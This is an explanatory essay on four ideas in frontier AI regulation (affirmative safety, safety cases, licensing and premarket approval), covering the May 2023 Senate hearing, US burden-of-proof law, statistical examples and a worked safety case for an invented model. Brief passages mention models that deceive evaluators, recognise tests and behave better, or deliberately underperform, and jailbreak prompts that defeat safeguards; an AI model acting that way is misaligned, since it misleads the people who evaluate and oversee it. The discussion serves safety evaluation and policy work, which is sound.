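# Affirmative safety, safety cases, licensing and premarket approval: four ideas in AI regulation and how they differ

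## The four terms and how they came to be run together

Affirmative safety, the safety case, licensing and premarket approval are four ideas about how a society controls dangerous activities. Regulators in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and medicine have long used versions of them, and since 2023 legislators, company executives and researchers have proposed all four for artificial intelligence (AI). People in that debate often use the terms interchangeably to mean that a government checks AI models before the public gets them. But each term has a narrower meaning, and two proposals with the same label can place quite different duties on a developer.

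### What each term means

Affirmative safety requires a developer to show that its activity keeps risk below a set level, so missing evidence counts against the developer. Suppose two families live beside a frozen pond. The mother in one house lets her children skate unless she finds thin ice. The father next door lets his children skate only after they have drilled a hole and measured ten centimetres of ice. If nobody has measured the ice, only her children skate. The two parents place the burden of proof differently, which is the legal term for the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle a question. The ten centimetres corresponds to an acceptable risk threshold, the level of risk below which an activity counts as safe enough.

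A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A teacher planning a hill walk for thirty pupils makes a simple one when she writes down her claim (this walk is safe for this class in June), her reasons, such as a short route and two adults with first-aid training, and the evidence for each reason. Her argument would not cover the same walk in January. It also does not determine who reads it or whether the reader may cancel the walk.

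Under a licensing rule, a person, firm or facility needs permission to carry on an activity. The permission has conditions, and the issuer can withdraw it. The driving licence is a familiar example. The state examines the driver, may require glasses, and can take the licence away after a serious offence, but it does not examine each journey.

Premarket approval applies to each product separately. Nobody may release a product until an authority has approved it, as with a new medicine. A craft fair organiser who inspects every toy before it goes on a stall applies the same rule on a small scale. A toymaker with a spotless twenty-year record still has to wait for a decision on each new toy, and a newcomer can sell a toy as soon as it passes.

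These definitions give four questions to ask about any law or proposal. Who must prove that the activity is safe? What form must the proof take? Who may take part in the activity? Who decides on each product, and when? A statute may cover all four questions or only one. If it requires a licence for training large models but does not assign the burden of proof, officials and courts will have to decide who loses when the tests are inconclusive.

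### When a rule applies

Regulatory theorists distinguish *ex ante* regulation, which happens before an authority authorises a product, from *ex post* regulation, which happens afterwards (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). For medicines, clinical trials come before authorisation, and afterwards the regulator can still change the label, monitor reports of harm or take the drug off the market. Premarket approval is *ex ante* by definition. Licensing is both, because the authority grants permission beforehand and can revoke it later. A legislature could demand a safety case at either stage, and could likewise put the burden of proof on a developer whose product has been on sale for years.

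Most of the AI proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 in this class, but newer models have since displaced all three. Carpenter and Ezell write that frontier systems are usually general-purpose, are expensive to research and develop, have abilities that people can use for harm as well as good, and pose risks to society as a whole that no single user causes.

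A frontier model passes through stages, and a rule can apply at any of them. The developer first trains the model by running enormous amounts of computation over data until the model acquires its abilities. The developer may then use the model internally, for its own programming or research, before releasing it. Release takes two main forms. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests through an interface (an API), or it can publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Once the weights are published, anyone with a copy can run the model and the developer cannot recall it.

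The stage at which a rule applies matters as much as what it requires. Salvador proposes that a regulator authorise a training run before it begins, agree on a list of requirements while it proceeds, and check the developer's experiments against that list before release. Even so, the first implementation problem *Certified Safe* lists is that a developer might deploy a model without permission, for instance inside its own company. A rule that applied only at release would not cover internal use.

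People in this debate often speak of a *gate*, a point that an activity cannot lawfully pass without a decision or the end of a waiting period. Premarket approval puts a gate at release. The term doesn't specify who has to prove what to the gatekeeper, which causes much of the confusion.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned three witnesses about rules for AI: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

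Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, observing that nobody can simply build a reactor because a commission governs how plants are built and licenses them. He asked Altman whether the government should license "these tools", and Altman agreed. He then asked Montgomery a slightly different question, whether a company should need a licence to *produce* one of the tools. None of the witnesses remarked on the difference, but a licence for each tool comes close to premarket approval, while a licence to produce tools is licensing in the strict sense.

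When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, Marcus first proposed a safety review "like we use with the FDA" before widespread deployment, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Marcus also wanted an agency to monitor released systems, with the power to recall them, so his answer combined premarket approval with oversight after release.

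Altman asked for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. This is licensing of an effort, but he also asked for specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, which is a condition on each product, and for independent audits by outside experts. He left unclear whether the agency would rule on each model or whether a passing score would be enough. He had also told Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, which would affect all of the company's products.

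A few minutes later Senator Mazie Hirono remarked that "two of you" had called for a licensing scheme, and asked whether they meant something like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). She did not name the two, but if she meant Altman and Marcus, she was counting an FDA-style review of products as licensing. Her two examples also differ, since the FCC licenses broadcasters while the FTC mostly acts against companies that have already broken the law. Altman replied that he wanted licensing for the far more powerful systems he expected, and that existing models did not require it.

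The written answers that followed in June are more careful but mix the terms just as much. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He cited air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as fields where licences are common, and added that the government could require licensees to assess risks before deployment. Drug manufacturing is an awkward example of licensing, since a drug company needs approval for each new medicine as well as permission to operate. A duty to assess risks also does not by itself settle what happens if the assessment is worrying or inconclusive.

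*Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) uses almost all of this vocabulary within five pages. Marcus asks for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that balances risks and benefits, which is a different test from keeping risk below a fixed level. He also wants something like clinical trials, and a duty on companies to put forward a safety case when they release a system on a large scale. Outside experts would evaluate the system and could demand more data. He calls for "licensing and watermarking" of AI systems so that victims can trace who is liable. Elsewhere, a licence is what a company buys from an author before training on a copyrighted book. Marcus therefore joins premarket review, the safety case and a form of registration under the name of licensing, and he does not say whether a system could be released if the evidence were unclear.

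Altman's position later changed. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 call for a licensing agency with his May 2025 Senate testimony, in which he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

### The same mixture in the research literature

Careful researchers have also combined the ideas, sometimes on purpose. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a paper first written for the UK's AI Safety Summit of 2023, proposes "gating critical experiments". Above a certain amount of training computation, a developer could neither build nor deploy a system until it had given regulators affirmative evidence that the risk of human extinction stayed below an acceptable level. The rule combines affirmative safety with an approval requirement, which applies before the experiment and so earlier than ordinary premarket approval. Miotti combines them deliberately. He objects to AI companies' voluntary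 policies because, on his reading, they let development continue until auditors find danger, and an approval requirement that left the burden on auditors would be open to the same objection. He concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to show affirmative safety, so for now a strict version of his rule would work much like a ban.

Carpenter and Ezell report that observers have proposed "an FDA-style licensing regime" for frontier models. Their own term is approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to test, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step, such as selling the product. This is premarket approval with compulsory testing, yet their abstract calls the regulator's decision "government licensure". Drug regulators also use the word this way (the FDA issues a "biologics license" for each vaccine), so "licence" can refer to a decision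 on a molecule or to a permission for a firm. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulation governs the molecule even more than the firm. In the licensing proposals they collect, the activity that needs permission could be developing models, deploying them or running large data centres.

The label also affects who seems to support what. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. This definition combines premarket approval with affirmative safety. The report then names Altman among the public supporters of approval regulation, citing his written answers to the Senate. Those answers endorse licensing and risk assessments by the licensees, but they do not call for a regulator to decide on each model.

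All four ideas appear together in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how AI rules would fare under American constitutional and administrative law. Mark and Scher define approval regulation as a "licensing and certification framework" that clears a product for development and sale, and they expect companies to demonstrate safety before a regulator gives permission. Developers would need approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer access through an API. They would also have to make a safety case for release before development begins. This timing is odd because there is no system to test before training, so a developer could offer little more than a forecast and a plan for later experiments.

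Much of this confusion probably comes from the agencies that people use as models. Mark and Scher use the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, each of which does several jobs. The aviation agency approves the design of an aircraft type and separately approves its manufacture. The builder of a nuclear plant needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. Someone who asks for "an FDA for AI" hasn't specified which of the agency's jobs they mean.

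### One release under four rules

A single invented case makes the differences easier to see. A company called Alder has trained a model, Alder-3, and wants to release it on 1 March. Most of its safety tests went well, but the results are mixed on whether the model would help a novice make a deadly pathogen. Better tests would take four months.

Suppose the country's only rule is affirmative safety. Alder could go ahead on 1 March without any official's approval. But the company must be able to show that the pathogen risk is below the level set in law, and mixed results do not show that. If a regulator later took Alder to court, Alder would lose without the regulator having to prove the model dangerous. A prudent company would therefore spend the four months testing.

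If the law requires a safety case and nothing else, Alder's staff write their argument, and the part about pathogens has to address the mixed results. A careful reader can see how weak that part is. Alder still releases the model on 1 March, because no rule sets how strong the argument must be or lets the reader reject it.

A licensing authority would have assessed the company, Alder, rather than its model, Alder-3. It granted the licence two years ago, after inspecting the company's security and its testing staff, and Alder need not report the pathogen results unless a condition of the licence requires it. The release goes ahead on time. If Alder breaks a condition, the authority can withdraw the licence and halt all the company's work with such models, including harmless projects. A start-up with a better-tested model but no licence cannot release it.

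Under premarket approval, the start-up may apply on the same terms as Alder. Alder submits its test results and is still waiting for a decision when 1 March passes. How the authority handles the pathogen question depends on where the legislature has put the burden of proof. If the authority may refuse a model only when it finds the model dangerous, Alder-3 could be on sale in April without the four months of testing.

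## Affirmative safety: who has to prove what

Suppose the legislature in Alder's country responds to the mixed pathogen results by simply requiring the company to prove that Alder-3 is safe. The official who applies this rule will still need to know who must bring the evidence, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, how convincing it must be, and how safe the model must be. A legislature can decide each of these separately.

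The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence forward. Most schemes would put at least part of this duty on Alder, because it has the model, the test logs and the staff who ran the tests. The burden of persuasion is what lawyers today usually mean by the burden of proof, and it matters only if the evidence is inconclusive. A law might make Alder hand over every test result and still require the regulator to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous. That would not be an affirmative safety rule, because Alder would win whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

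The other two settings are easy to confuse because both can be percentages. The acceptable risk threshold is an amount of danger, and the standard of proof is the required degree of confidence that the true danger is below that amount. Requiring overwhelming proof that the chance of disaster is below one in a hundred combines a strict standard with a lax threshold. Requiring evidence that the chance is slightly more likely than not to be below one in a million does the opposite. It isn't obvious which would be harder for Alder to meet.

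### The American default

In the United States, the starting point is one sentence of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, a 1946 law on how federal agencies operate. In formal agency hearings, according to the National Archives' text of the act, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless a statute provides otherwise. Lawyers disagreed for decades about which of the two burdens that sentence meant, until the U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994).

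Andrew Ondecko had mined coal for 31 years when he applied for disability benefits for black lung disease. The evidence for and against him was equally strong, and the administrative judge ruled for him because the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule gave ties to the claimant. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, six to three. Justice O'Connor wrote that "burden of proof" in the 1946 Act meant the burden of persuasion, so a claimant whose evidence merely balances the other side's must lose. Her opinion also relied on *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), in which the Court had set the standard of proof for these hearings at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, and had declined to require the stricter "clear and convincing" evidence.

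The default therefore assigns the burden of persuasion and sets a standard of proof, but it does not set a threshold. For AI, it would probably put the burden on the company before release and on the agency afterward. A company that applies for permission to release a model is the proponent of an order, and so is an agency that wants a released model off the market. In either case, the proponent loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hearing rule, *Burden of proof*, likewise puts the burden on the applicant or the proponent of an order, unless the presiding officer decides otherwise.

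It is not always clear who the "proponent" is. Justice Souter's dissent quoted two New York bar committees that complained in 1945 that the applicant seems to be the proponent of an order granting a licence, while the agency seems to be the proponent of an order refusing one. The majority read the law as leaving the burden of persuasion on the applicant throughout. But it added that once an applicant has presented a credible case, the government has to rebut it and cannot "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence", in the words of the congressional committees of the time. An AI developer at such a hearing would have to persuade the agency, which would have to answer any credible evidence the developer presented.

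Sapper (2021), in *All the Tenacity of Original Sin*, argues that an agency cannot lawfully shift the burden of proof to those it regulates unless a statute allows it. A Washington lawyer and former deputy general counsel of a federal workplace-safety commission, he complains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does so anyway. One of his examples concerns underground storage tanks. EPA requires the owner of a temporarily closed tank to keep its leak detector running unless the tank is empty. EPA's appeals board decided that an owner had to prove his tank was empty. He offered no evidence, and the board thought it irrelevant that the agency had none either. By Sapper's account, the Supreme Court has not decided whether agencies may do this, so an agency that wrote affirmative safety for AI into its own regulations could expect a lawsuit.

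EPA's board defended a similar ruling about chemical waste by arguing that the operator was the one who knew what had happened on its site. The same reasoning would apply to AI developers, who know far more about their models than any official does. Sapper doubts that such a practical consideration can justify shifting the burden of persuasion, rather than just the duty to produce evidence. On his view, a regulator without a statute could make Alder open its files but would still lose if the files were inconclusive.

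### Statutes that keep the burden on the maker

Congress has sometimes changed the default, as in pesticide hearings, where the two burdens are split. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the side that wants to cancel a pesticide's registration must first present a case for cancelling it. But on every issue, "the ultimate burden of persuasion shall rest with the proponent of the registration", usually the manufacturer. A critic must therefore bring some evidence of harm, but if the evidence is then evenly balanced, the proponent loses.

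In 1976 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, explained that EPA can suspend a pesticide without first establishing that it is unsafe, because the pesticide statute keeps the burden of establishing safety on the registrant "at all times". The Supreme Court later rejected the D.C. Circuit's view of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act, but that Act makes an exception for statutes that assign the burden themselves.

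Drug regulation works in a similar way. FindLaw's *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof* reproduces the FDA's rule for hearings on drugs, devices and food additives. The party who contends that a product is safe bears the burden of proof, both when asking for approval and when contesting a withdrawal. A drug company therefore doesn't gain the benefit of the doubt by having sold its product for ten years. A legislature that wanted affirmative safety to continue after an AI model's release could borrow either arrangement.

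### A proposal for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would apply the idea to AI systems powerful enough to endanger whole societies. Regulators would list categories of risk and set an acceptable threshold for each, and developers would have to show that their development and deployment practices keep the risk below it. Four of the paper's eight sample categories get a threshold of 1 in 100,000: biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, major threats to national security and widespread loss of control over AI. Misinformation and growing discrimination get 1 in 10,000, while economic shock and concentration of power get 1 in 1,000. Wasil and colleagues offer these figures only as illustrations and leave the real choices to others.

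Developers would present technical and operational evidence. Some of the technical evidence would come from a model's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice trains the model by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to give answers the novice would believe. Other evidence would come from inside the model. A tester could mix deceptive models with honest ones, pick only questions on which they all behave identically, and see whether the developer's tools for reading a model's internal workings can still find the deceptive ones. A third source would be mathematical proof about how developers built the system.

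The operational evidence would cover the security of the model's weights, emergency plans, and what nuclear regulators call safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at reactors by interviewing staff, watching procedures and examining past decisions. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI companies could undergo similar assessments.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that little of the technical evidence was ready in 2024. Research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and few formal guarantees existed for frontier systems. The proposal also leaves out much of what a statute would need. For example, it doesn't specify whether the 1 in 100,000 limit applies to each model, each developer or each year, whereas the reactor standard it mentions, less than one case of core damage in 10,000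 years, is a rate over time. If the limit applied to each model and companies released a hundred models a year, the combined chance of an AI-enabled biological attack could approach 1 in 1,000 every year.

They also don't give a standard of proof, so a developer could not tell whether its best estimate would be enough or whether it had to be nearly certain. They hope for a regulatory body that would review the evidence, but they don't say who would sit on it, when in a model's life it would rule, or whether a developer would have to wait for the ruling. Their rule could be applied through a required check before release, yearly reviews, or lawsuits.

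Regulators may not be able to set such thresholds. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. They therefore recommend starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and making the rules more specific as officials learn. This creates a problem for affirmative safety. Without a threshold, a developer who must prove that its model is "safe" cannot know in advance what it has to prove, and the reviewer would in effect set the threshold case by case.

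### A worked example

For example, suppose the law allows a customer-service model one failure in 100,000 uses, where a failure is any answer that reveals another customer's address. The developer runs 500,000 independent trials that resemble real use. Whichever side has the burden of proof must prove its claim with 95 per cent confidence.

A model exactly at the limit would fail five times on average, but the number would vary by chance. The probability of one failure or none is e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5), or about 4 per cent, so a developer with at most one failure can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below the limit. Two failures are too many, because a model at the limit would have two or fewer about 12 per cent of the time. A regulator trying to prove a breach with the same confidence needs at least ten failures. A model at the limit would have ten or more only about 3 per cent of the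 time, but nine or more about 7 per cent of the time.

| Failures in 500,000 trials | Developer has the burden | Regulator has the burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Model goes ahead | Model goes ahead |
| 2 to 9 | Model stops | Model goes ahead |
| 10 or more | Model stops | Model stops |

The burden of proof changes the outcome only in the middle row, where the model fails between two and nine times. A model twice as safe as the law requires, with one failure in 200,000 uses, would land there about 71 per cent of the time, and a developer with the burden would have to hold it back. A model twice as dangerous as the law allows would land there about 46 per cent of the time, and a regulator with the burden would have to let it through. More testing would make the burden matter less often. With five million trials, a model twice as safe as required would almost always pass, whoever had the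 burden.

When there is less testing, the outcome depends almost entirely on who has the burden of proof. A model that fails exactly as often as the limit allows has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100,000 trials without a failure, so a perfect record of that length is not enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model is within the limit. A developer with the burden of proof would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, which a model at the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of achieving. If the regulator has the burden, the developer may go ahead after 100,000 trials, or none.

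American water regulators have tried both arrangements. Plants that discharge waste water test it on living organisms and compare their survival, growth or reproduction with that of a control group. A common way of analysing the results starts from the assumption that the water is not toxic, so a sloppy experiment that cannot detect a difference counts as a pass. In 2010 EPA published an alternative, the Test of Significant Toxicity, which starts from the opposite assumption, so the discharger has to show that the water is not toxic.

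EPA's *Module 6* (2024), part of an online course on these permits, gives the calculation:

t = (Yₜ − b × Y꜀) / √(sₜ²/nₜ + b² × s꜀²/n꜀)

Yₜ is the average result for organisms in the waste water, and Y꜀ is the average for the controls. The s² terms measure how much the results vary within each group, and the n terms are the numbers of test chambers. The threshold, b, is 0.75 for long-term tests, so organisms in the waste water must do at least three-quarters as well as the controls. If t exceeds a value from a standard table, the water passes. Otherwise it counts as toxic.

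Suppose control animals average 20 young each and exposed animals average 18. The numerator of t is 18 minus 15 (three quarters of 20), or 3. Whether 3 is enough to pass depends on the scatter, and a laboratory that halves the scatter in both groups doubles t. EPA lists this as one of the test's advantages, because better data can only help a discharger whose water is harmless.

The agency also adjusted the standard of proof to what laboratories could manage. After looking at routine laboratory performance, it set a separate tolerated chance of passing toxic water for each type of test, and it fixed the rate at which harmless water should fail at 5 per cent. A conference paper, *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk*, objects that the method presumes every sample is toxic until someone proves otherwise with high confidence, and that sewage works will therefore fail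 falsely more often. Those sewage works would be in the same position as the good models stuck in the middle row.

### Where counting trials stops working

Sampling suits the leaked addresses example, but it helps much less with the risks that dominate the debate on frontier models, partly because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose people use a model a billion times a day and the law tolerates one catastrophe in 100,000 years. That allows one catastrophe in about 36 quadrillion uses, and to show with 95 per cent confidence that the model meets this limit, the developer would need roughly 110 quadrillion trials without a catastrophe. Nobody can run that many. Nor can anyone run a real trial of whether a model helps to start a pandemic, so testers use substitutes such as virology quizzes or harmless laboratory tasks. How well a quiz score predicts a pandemic is a matter of judgement, and a million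 more quiz questions would not make that judgement any firmer.

A record without accidents can be misleading in the same way. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Earlier flights had returned safely despite eroded seals, and Feynman warned that this did not guarantee later flights would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion.

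The arithmetic above assumes that trials resemble ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the unusual input that works. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, which would just meet the limit in the example, a program that tries 300,000 random prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that succeeds. A real attacker would do better than random guessing. Anyone who finds such a prompt can publish it, and the safeguards may then fail almost every time someone copies it. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that current systems were highly vulnerable to such attacks.

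There was also reportedly evidence by 2024 that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even 500,000 good results may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Is the rule a ban?

These difficulties lead to the most common complaint about affirmative safety, that it asks for something impossible. Lawyers call such a demand the devil's proof, because a witness might show that the devil exists but no witness could show that he doesn't. A developer who has to prove that no user will ever extract a pathogen recipe seems to be in the same position. If so, a regulation that puts the burden of proof on developers amounts to a ban on frontier AI.

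Miotti, an advocate of the rule, provides some of the best support for this objection in the September 2025 version of *Taking control*. He argues that tests for dangerous capabilities would need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and capabilities and a reliable way to measure each capability, and that none of these exists. He adds that people regularly discover new abilities in AI systems long after millions have begun to use them. He is criticising companies' voluntary policies, but a developer trying to prove safety would have to rely on the same tests.

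The prospect of a ban doesn't trouble him, because he wants to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a measure of total computation. Only a multinational institution could go further, once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. At the other extreme, Altman asked the Senate in May 2025 for regulation that does not slow the companies down. A rule that delays a release until the tests are done will always fail that condition, however achievable the tests are.

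Whether proving safety is impossible depends on the risk limit and the standard of proof. Proof does not mean certainty in court or in statistics. At 95 per cent confidence, and with no failures, it takes about 3,000 trials to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30 million to show that it is below one in ten million. The standard of proof matters much less than the limit. For the one-in-100,000 limit, raising the standard to 99 per cent increases the trials needed from about 300,000 to about 460,000, and lowering it to 50 per cent, a crude stand-in for "more likely than not", cuts them to about 69,000. A legislature could turn a proof requirement into a ban by setting the limit at zero, but many other combinations of limit and standard would let careful developers through.

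A developer can also prove a narrower claim than "the model is safe". Alder could ask novices to attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, some with Alder-3 and some with only textbooks and a search engine, and show that the first group did not outperform the second by more than a set margin. This would be the kind of bounded claim that a safety case contains, and the margin would serve the same purpose as b in the waste-water test. Alder could narrow the claim further by selling the model only to customers it has vetted.

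But this reply weakens as models improve. Once a model can give real help with a pathogen, Alder can no longer argue that the model lacks that ability, and has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold against people trying to defeat them.

For the gravest categories, the objection that the rule amounts to a ban is strong, at least on the evidence Wasil and colleagues described. No test in their paper could show that the chance of losing control of an AI system is below 1 in 100,000. A regulator might accept the opinion of a panel of specialists instead, and then the rule would not be a ban. But the figure would reflect opinion more than measurement, and two honest panels might differ by a factor of a hundred.

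If tests cannot show that Alder-3 is safe, they may well be unable to show that it is dangerous either, so a regulator who must prove danger before the first disaster may face an impossible task too. Lawyers have sometimes dealt with impossible proofs by moving the burden to the party with access to the evidence. For example, a patent holder cannot see which process a rival uses inside its factory, but the rival can easily show it. The same reasoning favours putting the burden on AI developers, though less strongly where the developer cannot find out either, because the burden of proof then only determines who bears the consequences of not knowing. Blocking a harmless model deprives its users of the benefits, while releasing a dangerous one may do irreversible damage. People who disagree about the burden of proof usually disagree about how likely and how serious those two mistakes are.

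The burden of proof also affects how long a model's dangers stay unknown. A company that may release its model unless someone proves it dangerous gains little from searching for dangers, and a bad result can only hurt it. If the company must prove safety instead, it has the same reason to pay for better tests as the waste-water discharger. That incentive works only if the company can produce the proof. If Alder's scientists concluded that no experiment could satisfy the regulator, the company would have no more reason to fund one than it had before the rule existed.

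## Safety cases: a structured argument that a system is safe enough

A developer with the burden of proof needs both test results and an explanation of why they mean that releasing the model is safe, written so that a sceptical reader can check it step by step. British engineers developed this kind of argument over several decades and called it a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call such arguments "defensible", which is a good word because the author should expect someone to challenge the argument.

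### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and fills in each part for an imaginary frontier model. The scope, or context, describes the model, who can access it, the safeguards around it and the assumptions being made. In the paper's example, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people use with the model, and must write a new case once the improvement exceeds that.

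The objective, or top claim, is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a chance below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence such as test reports, expert opinions and forecasts supports the smaller claims.

The top claim in a safety case has to be about an outcome. If a teacher argues that her hill walk is safe because she followed the school's checklist, she must also explain why following it keeps pupils from getting hurt. Similarly, many AI companies have a safety framework, a company-wide plan that sets limits on what a model may be able to do before the company adds safeguards. A developer can argue that its new model stays within those limits, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must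 also explain why a model within them is safe enough to release.

A good safety case also addresses the reasons it might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, while others only remove the reason for believing it. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees. Ice on the floor would show that the room is cold. If you learned that the thermometer always reads 20, the reading would no longer be evidence, though the room might still be warm. People easily miss this second kind of defeater because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

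### Two ways to draw the argument

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so authors usually draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, rectangles hold claims, or "goals". Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a claim is split into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence. Rounded boxes give context, ovals hold assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal that still needs support.

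The other common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard. It has fewer shapes, with ellipses for claims, rounded boxes for arguments and rectangles for evidence. It differs from GSN mainly in how it links a claim to its support. A GSN strategy might read "consider each way into the network in turn", while a CAE argument should explain why dealing with those ways is enough to establish the larger claim. This leads a reader to ask whether the list is complete. A GSN author can put the same explanation in a justification oval, but many diagrams don't include one.

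A diagram in either notation makes it easy to see when a claim has no supporting evidence, but it doesn't fix a bad argument, and the reader still has to judge whether the evidence it does show is useful.

### A small case for Alder-3

Suppose Alder wants to argue that Alder-3 is too weak to break into a well-run company's network, and will remain so for a year after release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. The developer assumes that attackers have the model with no restrictions on it, and argues that they still could not cause the disaster.

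Alder cannot let the model attack real companies, so it uses proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that any model capable of the real attack could complete. It can't rely on the model's ordinary performance, because a model may do much better with a well-chosen prompt, and an advanced one might deliberately underperform. Alder therefore fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on worked solutions to similar tasks, then tests it again. The table adapts the steps that Clymer and colleagues list, but the evidence in it is invented.

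| Sub-claim | Alder's evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's testers thought of the ways in that real attackers would | Two security firms made their own lists and found nothing important to add | Attackers later build better software around the model |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot use any of those ways in | Each of 50 past break-ins included a step like one of the tasks | A model might get in without that step |
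| Alder-3 fails the tasks even after fine-tuning | No success in 300 attempts | The scoring program missed some successes |
| Fine-tuning brings out any relevant ability the model has | Engineers fine-tuned it on 30 solutions by two employees | The model could succeed by a method neither employee used |
| Alder-3 will not gain the ability within a year | It also fails much easier versions of the tasks | A customer trains it further |

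How much the 300 failed attempts, seemingly the strongest evidence in the table, can show depends on the 30 solutions. Suppose a reviewer finds that both employees trained at the same firm and solved every task in the same way. Fine-tuning may then have taught Alder-3 one method that it is bad at and left out another that it is good at. The 300 failures would be expected whether the model cannot do the tasks or can do them but hasn't been taught to show it. Running 3,000 more attempts would not help, because Alder would be testing the same badly prepared model.

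The problem also affects the last row, because the easier versions of the tasks relied on the same fine-tuning. Only the two claims at the top of the table are unaffected, and neither is about Alder-3 in particular. In a diagram, the 30 solutions would probably appear as one circle under one goal, so a reader might not notice that most of the case depends on them.

Alder could try to repair the case by hiring more varied experts to write solutions. It could also test the fine-tuning by training a copy of the model to hide an ability it certainly has, then checking whether 30 solutions of the same kind bring the ability back. If they don't, Alder has to find a better method or give up the inability argument.

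Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If the reviewer is only 50 per cent confident in the claim about fine-tuning, the chance falls to about 41 per cent.

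A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails, so these figures are not the chance that the model is safe. To get a risk figure, the reviewer also needs to know how likely a catastrophe is if a sub-claim is false. Suppose that chance is one in 100, and zero if all the sub-claims hold. The 77 per cent case then leaves a risk of about 0.23 per cent, more than twice the 0.1 per cent that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit. Nothing in Alder's case supports the guess of one in 100, because the case argues only that the sub-claims are true.

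### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

The safety case spread through British industry largely because of accidents. On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas liquids leaked and exploded, the fire ruptured gas pipelines connected to other platforms, and 167 people died.

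Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He found that the platform's system of work permits had broken down, so the night shift didn't learn about the missing valve, and he criticised the government's inspections as superficial. His recommendations included a safety case for every offshore installation. Until then, offshore rules had mostly prescribed particular equipment and procedures. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people in several industries to question this approach, because it did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system.

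The government put the recommendation into law with the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. Operators had to show that they had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, had reduced the risks to the lowest level reasonably practicable, and had an adequate management system.

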